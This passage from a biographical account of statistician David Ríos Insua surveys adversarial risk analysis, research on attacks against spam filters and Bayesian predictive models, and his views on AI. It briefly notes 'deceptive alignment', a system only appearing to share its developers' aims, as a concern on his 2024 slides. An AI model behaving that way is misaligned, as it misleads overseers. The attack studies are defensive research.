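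Harsanyi (1982) replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. He argued that equilibrium concepts describe what it means to act rationally when everyone expects everyone else to be rational, so rejecting them throws away "an important piece of information". He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even if they doubt each other's rationality. *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a note on the exchange, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said that managers should attend to their differences.

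Harsanyi's objection is valid against anyone who simply guesses the opponent's probabilities. It is weaker against ARA, which normally assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility and so uses the information that he is rational. ARA leaves open whether he also expects the defender to be rational, but a defender who believes he does can include this in her model. However, assuming a rational attacker exposes ARA to one of Banks and colleagues' own criticisms of game theory, that it assumes opponents who are perfectly logical and can compute without limit. An attacker who solves his own problem exactly is not much more realistic. They admitted that "none of these criticisms is a sockdologer argument", meaning a decisive one, and that ARA calculations can be as complex as those of game theory.

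ARA also makes it easier to drop the assumption that the attacker is rational. A defender might assign a probability of one third to each of three kinds of attacker, then average over them: one who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who assumes the defender doesn't think strategically.

### What does he think I think?

If the attacker can't see the defence, a model of his decision has to include his beliefs about the defender. Those depend on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. Assuming common knowledge ends this regress. In ARA, the analyst instead follows it only as far as the defender has relevant information, then ends it with a rule of thumb or a distribution that favours no option.

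Researchers on strategic behaviour describe this in levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on. Banks and colleagues cited experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments studied ordinary players rather than terrorist organisations.

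In the air-marshal example of Ríos and Ríos Insua, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing its choice. The government thinks it faces one of two kinds of attacker. The first, with probability 0.8, analyses the government's problem before acting. To model him, Ríos and Ríos Insua went one level further down, to the probability of a hijacking that he thinks the government assumes, and treated every value as equally likely. They couldn't say how the second kind reasons, so they assumed directly that he expects marshals with a probability of around 0.75. In 10,000 simulations, the first kind attacked 84 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent, or 75 per cent overall. The government's expected utility was then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. On these figures, marshals remain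 the better choice as long as the probability of an attempt exceeds about 0.31, so in this example the regress could stop at almost any level without changing the decision.

It matters much more in the auction of Ríos and colleagues. Daphne values an object at 100 and thinks that her rival, Apollo, values it at between 60 and 90. Each makes one sealed bid. She believes that he expects her to underestimate his valuation by about 50 and to bid about 70 per cent of that low estimate. He will therefore bid low, and her best bid is 30.6. If she instead doesn't know what he expects, and assumes that he considers every bid she could make up to some high limit equally likely, his best bid is half his valuation and hers rises to about 44. Ríos and Ríos Insua therefore required the distribution that closes the regress to pass a sensitivity check. If changing that distribution changes the advice, the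 defender needs more intelligence about her opponent.

Modelling the opponent's beliefs can also show when to mislead him. In another of their examples, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites. The attacker doesn't know the division, but she thinks he overestimates what Site 1 has. He will see any transfer she makes and then attack one site. If the division were common knowledge, she would leave it equal, and an attack would fail half the time. Given her beliefs, she should move 15 per cent of her resources from Site 1 to Site 2, because she expects him to take the transfer as confirmation that Site 1 was well supplied and to attack Site 2 with probability 0.94. By her estimate, this raises the chance that the attack fails to about 63 per cent. But if she has misread him and he attacks Site 1, the chance is only 35 per cent.

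Supplying these beliefs is demanding. For a level-1 analysis, the defender must describe the attacker's utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes and his expectations about her. A level-2 analysis adds what he believes about her utilities, her probabilities and her expectations about him. Ríos and Ríos Insua saw an advantage in breaking the problem down this way, because different experts can judge different parts. An expert on a terrorist group may well find it easier to say what the group wants than to give the probability of an attack next year. But the analyst can't question the attacker, and in the worked example the recommendation came entirely from a guess that his gain was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. When there is a record of earlier attacks, the defender can start from the frequency of each kind and adjust it with her prior beliefs, as long as the attacker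 still behaves the same way.

### Cybersecurity and faster computation

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) combines deliberate attacks on a company's computers, modelled with ARA, and accidental threats, modelled with ordinary risk analysis, in one analysis. It treats insurance as one of the protections a company can buy, so the company can compare a policy with a technical measure by their effects on its expected utility. The AXA Research Fund, which paid for the chair Ríos Insua held at the time, reports that the work on cybersecurity led to a prototype tool, but does not report how companies fared with it.

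Companies may have to choose among millions of combinations of defensive measures. The basic ARA procedure is slow at this scale because the computer has to simulate the attacker's reply to each defence before it can compare them. Ríos Insua worked on this problem with Roi Naveiro, Tahir Ekin and Alberto Torres Barrán, using a technique called augmented probability simulation. The computer treats the decision as random and samples decisions and outcomes together, so that each decision turns up in proportion to its expected utility and the best one turns up most often. This combines simulation and optimisation in a single step, and the computer spends most of its time on promising options.

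They described it in the *European Journal of Operational Research*, in a paper called "Augmented probability simulation methods for sequential games". The BBVA Foundation and the Spanish Society of Statistics and Operations Research (SEIO) gave the paper their 2023 award for the best methodological contribution in operations research. According to the BBVA Foundation's *Roi Naveiro Flores, Tahir Ekin, David Ríos Insua and Alberto Torres Barrán* (2023), the paper's algorithms work best when there are many possible decisions, and can help firms weigh their vulnerability to attack against the cost of security tools.

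### Recent use

In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Concepts and methods in adversarial risk analysis*, Ríos Insua drew examples of the method from national security, cybersecurity, business competition and machine learning.

Other researchers now use the method without him. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a military convoy crossing a city during an insurgency. The paper builds on a 2025 study by Caballero and colleagues, in which a traveller with no opponent chooses a route with uncertain costs and rewards. Banks and colleagues add an insurgent leader who can cut the reward at one neighbouring junction by 30 per cent before each move. He may pick the most valuable junction, or the second most valuable because he expects the convoy's commander to avoid the first. She starts with no view about which kind of opponent he is, and learns from the rewards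 she finds.

The paper tested this on 100 simulated road networks, each with 36 junctions and 60 roads. The commander did better if she had accurate beliefs about the costs and rewards and allowed for how her opponent made choices. This approach takes more computation because she must consider at every new junction whether or not he has interfered there. The number of cases she must track therefore doubles with each move unless she discards the unlikely ones.

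## Machine learning under attack and his public views on AI

From 2018, Ríos Insua and his colleagues applied adversarial risk analysis to programs that learn from data. A spam filter is a simple example, because spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them. The filter's owner is the defender and has to predict what the attacker, the spammer, will do.

### When the data change

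A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, after learning from examples that people have labelled. Standard methods assume that these examples and the items that arrive later are independent draws from the same source. Under this assumption, words common in past spam should be just as common in future spam. A spammer who rewords messages to avoid the filter breaks this assumption.

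Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a certain word appears in 90 per cent of spam and 20 per cent of legitimate mail. If nobody tampers with the messages, one without the word is spam with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. If spammers delete the word from 60 per cent of the spam that contains it, the share of spam that arrives without it rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the probability that a message without it is spam rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.8) = 0.44.

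If passing a spam message is twice as bad as blocking a good one, the filter should block any message with more than a one-in-three chance of being spam. It should therefore pass messages without the word if nobody tampers with them, but block them if spammers delete the word 60 per cent of the time. Messages with the word are still probably spam, so in the second case a filter that looks only at this word should block everything. A real filter checks many words, so it has better options.

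The table gives the costs per 100 messages, counting 1 for each good message blocked and 2 for each spam message passed.

| How often spammers delete the word | Probability that a message without it is spam | Cost of blocking only messages with the word | Cost of blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.11 | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 29 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 74 | 50 |

The two rules have equal costs when spammers delete the word one third of the time. To choose between them, the owner only needs to know whether the true rate is higher or lower.

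Image recognition is vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a fairly simple neural network, a model made of layers of adjustable units, to recognise handwritten digits. Slight alterations to the images reduced its accuracy from 99 per cent to 62 per cent. It classified one altered 2 as a 7, although people could still see that it was a 2.

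### Adding a model of the attacker

To use the corrected probability, the owner has to estimate how often spammers will make each change. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo, Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri, 2018) gives a four-step method for doing this with adversarial risk analysis. Researchers had treated the problem as a game since 2004, usually under the common knowledge assumption, which the 2018 method drops.

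1. **Train an ordinary classifier on clean messages.** This gives the share of spam and the probability p(x | spam) of each original message x among spam, and the same for legitimate mail.
2. **List the possible originals.** When a message x′ arrives, the program lists every message that a spammer could have turned into it.
3. **Simulate the spammer.** For each original, the program estimates the probability that he turns x into x′ by simulating his best choice many times, as adversarial risk analysis does for any attacker.
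4. **Classify.** The probability of receiving x′ from a spammer is the sum, over all the originals, of p(x | spam) multiplied by the probability of the change. The program combines this with the figures for legitimate mail and picks the class with the higher expected utility.

In the one-word example, the sum has two terms: 0.1 for spam that never had the word and 0.9 × 0.6 for spam that lost it.

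The hardest input to estimate is the probability the spammer assigns to the filter catching an altered message, because it depends on what he thinks the owner believes about him. Naveiro and colleagues stopped this regress early by assuming that his estimate lies around the probability the filter would give, with a spread that the owner sets according to how well she knows him.

### The spam experiment

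Naveiro and colleagues compared the method with naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent of one another within each class. They used a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only which of 54 words each email contained. In each of 100 repetitions, they trained the filters on three quarters of the emails and tested them on the rest. A simulated spammer could add one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message.

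| Filter | Test messages | Accuracy | Spam missed | Good mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Original | 88.6% | 19% | about 7% |
| Naive Bayes | Altered | 76.1% | 50% | about 7% |
| With attacker model | Altered | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

The published tables give the share of good mail that naive Bayes blocked as 0.680. This must be a misprint for 0.068, because a filter that blocked 68 per cent of good mail could not be 88.6 per cent accurate on these emails.

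The filter with the attacker model did better on altered messages than naive Bayes did on the originals. The simulated spammer could easily add a word and nearly always did, so a message that looked like unaltered spam was probably legitimate. Taking this into account let the filter block much less legitimate mail. The advantage would probably shrink against real spammers who often don't alter their messages.

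When the spammer could add two words, the filter with the attacker model was 90.4 per cent accurate on the same emails, compared with 72.4 per cent for naive Bayes. On two other collections, the filter with the attacker model was 82.4 and 95.8 per cent accurate, compared with 53.4 and 80.0 per cent for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes missed all the spam in both collections.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the attacker came from the same model as the defence. His gains and costs were the averages of those assumed in the filter. Naveiro and colleagues also tested cases where his estimate of the chance of being caught differed from the one assumed in the filter. Their filter did about as well as a game-theoretic one that took his estimate as known when the difference was small, and better when it was large. Its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent throughout. They didn't test wrong assumptions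 about his gains and costs in the same way.

The method is also slow. A spammer free to add or remove any of the 54 words could produce 2⁵⁴ different messages, so the analyst has to limit how many changes to consider. Checking a random half of the possible originals at least halved the typical computing time and lowered accuracy only from 91.9 to 90.5 per cent. Checking a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1 per cent.

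### Beyond spam

In "Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives", Ríos Insua and colleagues extended the approach from spam filters to machine learning in general. The article appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2023, according to ICMAT DataLab's *Papers*, his group's publication list. It covers attackers who tamper with the training data and those who alter the items a trained classifier receives. It also distinguishes attackers by whether they know all, some or none of the defender's system.

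The article also deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The usual methods assume that the environment responds in a stable way, but an opponent who is learning keeps changing his behaviour. Ríos Insua and colleagues illustrated this with the game of Chicken. If one player stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the second loses 2. If both stand firm, each loses 4, and if both yield, neither gains anything. Two ordinary learning programs converged badly. A program that predicted its opponent's moves from their past frequency learned to stand firm while the opponent yielded, the best result it could get. The game is very small, but it shows the benefit of predicting an opponent instead of treating him as part of the environment.

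Víctor Gallego developed much of this work on reinforcement learning in his doctorate, which Ríos Insua supervised with David Gómez-Ullate. His thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), also combined the attacker model with faster Bayesian computation to protect classifiers. This mattered because the 2018 method needs an explicit model of how each class produces its data, which naive Bayes provides but many neural networks do not. ICMAT DataLab lists a later article, "Protecting Classifiers from Attacks", which Gallego, Naveiro, Redondo, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri published in *Statistical Science* in 2024.

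### Training against the worst case

The usual defence for neural networks is adversarial training. For each training example, the computer looks for the permitted alteration that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. The defender doesn't need any beliefs about who the attacker is or what he wants, which is an advantage because she often has little reliable information about him.

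She does have to decide which alterations to permit. A common rule for images is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. Rios Insua and colleagues objected that real attackers don't have to obey such limits, citing a printed sticker that makes a classifier misread a scene. They also cited evidence that adversarial training doesn't fully protect neural networks.

In the one-word example, blocking every message gives a loss of 50 per 100 messages, however often spammers delete the word. Every other fixed rule gives a loss of at least 100 at some deletion rate, so an owner who guards against the worst case will block everything. If she has good evidence that spammers delete the word only 10 per cent of the time, she can block only messages with the word and reduce the loss to 29. But if the rate is actually 60 per cent, the loss is 74. A model of the attacker therefore helps when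 the defender has good information about him, and can do harm when she doesn't. The 2018 experiment did not include adversarial training, so it cannot show whether that or modelling the attacker works better in practice.

### Attacks on Bayesian models

Ríos Insua has long recommended Bayesian models, partly because they provide a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. In 2020 he and his co-authors cited a result that certain idealised Bayesian neural networks cannot be misled by small changes to their inputs. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) found that the approximate versions people can compute are vulnerable, and that an attacker can change the measure of uncertainty as well as the prediction.

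One experiment used a model that predicts house values in California from eight features of a district. The attacker tried to make it predict twice the average value. The typical gap between prediction and target was 2.27 in the data's units before the attack, 0.36 after small alterations and 0.025 after larger ones. The attack was less effective on a model of the energy needed to heat buildings, where the same larger alterations reduced the gap only from 5.96 to 3.52.

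In another experiment, a winery slightly misreported the measurements of a wine to a rating agency. In the agency's model, this raised the probability that the wine's quality was above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90 per cent.

Arce and colleagues also trained a Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The network should be confident about digits and uncertain about letters, so that users can set the letters aside. Small alterations to the digits made the network so uncertain about them that users could barely tell them from letters this way. Making it confident about letters was harder, but larger alterations to the letters also nearly removed the difference in uncertainty.

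These attackers knew the whole model. In further tests on the wine model, an attacker who had the training data but didn't know the network's design did almost as well, so keeping the design secret is weak protection. An attacker with only a third of the data did worse but still changed the prediction a lot. Arce and colleagues suggested guarding the most influential inputs, but called this and similar measures only partial solutions.

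### Benefits and dangers of AI

Ríos Insua gave his fullest public account of AI in his 2021 speech to the Academy, where he illustrated its benefits with projects he had worked on. These included RIMAS, the aviation safety system, and a model of cardiovascular risk. His group built the model from almost five million records of workers' annual medical check-ups, supplied without names by a private company. For an overweight, inactive and anxious man in his late forties or early fifties who slept badly, the estimated probability of high blood pressure was 38.3 per cent. It was 9.8 per cent for a similar man of normal weight, and 3.7 per cent with all four conditions improved. Ríos Insua concluded that a diet seemed the most effective measure, but the figures compare different groups of people and don't show how much one man's risk would fall if he lost weight.

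He also described social robots from Aisoy, a firm he had helped found. The robots keep elderly people and patients company and help teach children, including those with special needs. Their simulated emotions influence their decisions and are meant to make them easier to live with.

He then named three dangers: profiling, attacks on AI systems, and opacity. He illustrated profiling with his own marketing projects. His team could use a payment app's location records to work out where people lived and worked. Combined with maps, such records can also reveal people's habits, income and religion. Messages on social networks can add their personality traits, so a company or political campaign can choose when, where and how to persuade each person. He noted that European data protection law strictly limits such profiling, and wanted the public to better understand what their data are worth.

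He called deep neural networks opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they reach their decisions. He thought this was especially serious in defence, health and finance, and where a system discriminates against a group. He said that simpler models that people can understand are good enough in some fields. His example, from his own work, was a program that learns the rules of games such as dominoes by observation and stores the rules in a form that can be put into ordinary language.

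### Uncertainty and general AI

Ríos Insua also criticised the way most AI systems learn. Training usually finds the single set of parameters that best fits the data and ignores how uncertain those parameters are. He said that accounting for this uncertainty was "crucial" for safer and fairer AI. His examples show why it matters for safety, but he did not explain the link with fairness. One image classifier was right 93 per cent of the time but classified an ostrich as a cat. A self-driving car that misidentifies an object will also predict the object's movements badly, and it can be cautious only if it has some measure of its uncertainty.

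He proposed Bayesian learning as a remedy, though he admitted that complex problems would need computing methods nobody had yet found. The 2025 experiments suggest another difficulty, that an attacker may be able to manipulate the measure of uncertainty.

He also commented on the idea that reinforcement learning could lead to general AI. He thought researchers should focus on settings with several agents and use adversarial risk analysis there instead of game theory.

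### The distracted driver

Ríos Insua expected automated vehicles to transform road transport by reducing accidents and helping people who cannot drive to get around, but also by eliminating jobs such as taxi driving. Engineers rank these vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with full automation. Ríos Insua considered levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself only under certain conditions and may ask the driver to take over when those conditions no longer hold.

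This leads to what he called the fundamental dilemma of such cars, which arises when the car predicts danger and the driver is distracted. If the car hands over control, the driver may crash. If it keeps control, it must make life-and-death decisions in conditions it was not built for, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a disaster.

Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023), in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*, proposed that the car choose the action with the highest expected utility. The car repeatedly predicts the state of the road and the driver over the next few seconds, then compares driving itself, handing control to the driver and making an emergency stop. In a simulation with slippery roads, the car withheld control from distracted drivers more often once puddles became likely enough, and the expected utility rose. The emergency stop eases the dilemma by giving the car a third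 choice whenever it can stop safely. The method doesn't settle who is responsible, and Ríos Insua and Naveiro said such questions have no simple answers.

Someone also has to choose the utilities. A manufacturer might give more weight to its passengers than to pedestrians. In the 2021 speech, Ríos Insua proposed that, after an accident, investigators could run the manufacturer's utility function through many simulated situations to check whether the car obeyed the rules. This would expose the manufacturer's priorities, but regulators would still have to decide which priorities to allow.

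In 2021 Ríos Insua expected safety and reliability problems to keep automated vehicles at levels 3 and 4 for the next decade. That decade ends around 2031, so in 2026 it is too early for a final judgment on his prediction. He was no more optimistic in 2023, when he and Naveiro estimated that fully autonomous vehicles would take about 20 years, even though Mercedes-Benz had by then won approval for a level 3 car and other companies were testing levels 4 and 5 in tightly controlled conditions.

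### A national institute for data science

At the end of the 2021 speech, Ríos Insua called for a national data science institute, perhaps like Britain's Alan Turing Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on public decisions and on the mathematical foundations of the methods. He complained that few government departments made systematic use of their data, although governments had pioneered quantitative methods. CSIC had separate institutes for mathematics and statistics until the early 1980s, and only the mathematics institute had been refounded. He also wanted schools to teach statistical reasoning instead of recipes and printed tables.

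### Language models, regulation and extinction

Ríos Insua gave his next overview in a CSIC lecture in Valencia on 3 July 2024, by which time language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had become widespread. His slides, *Una intro a la IA subsimbólica* (Ríos Insua, 2024), list his own uses for AI, including summarising information, preparing projects and writing first versions of computer programs. They also warn of very serious errors. In his example, ChatGPT identified sulphuric acid as "osmium tetroxide" and put its confidence at 100 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so the example no longer shows how accurate they are on chemistry, but it illustrates his older complaint about systems that misjudge their own uncertainty.

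On the closing slide, Ríos Insua asked whether there was too much hype and referred to the need for regulation, naming the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. He also listed security, "deceptive alignment", in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, and "responsible scaling", which means matching safety measures to a model's abilities. On the idea that AI could bring the end of *Homo sapiens*, he wrote only "Ufff…", the same reaction he gave to the claim that large amounts of data make the scientific method obsolete. The remark sounds sceptical, but the slide contains no argument or probability, so it is not enough evidence of a considered position on catastrophic risk.
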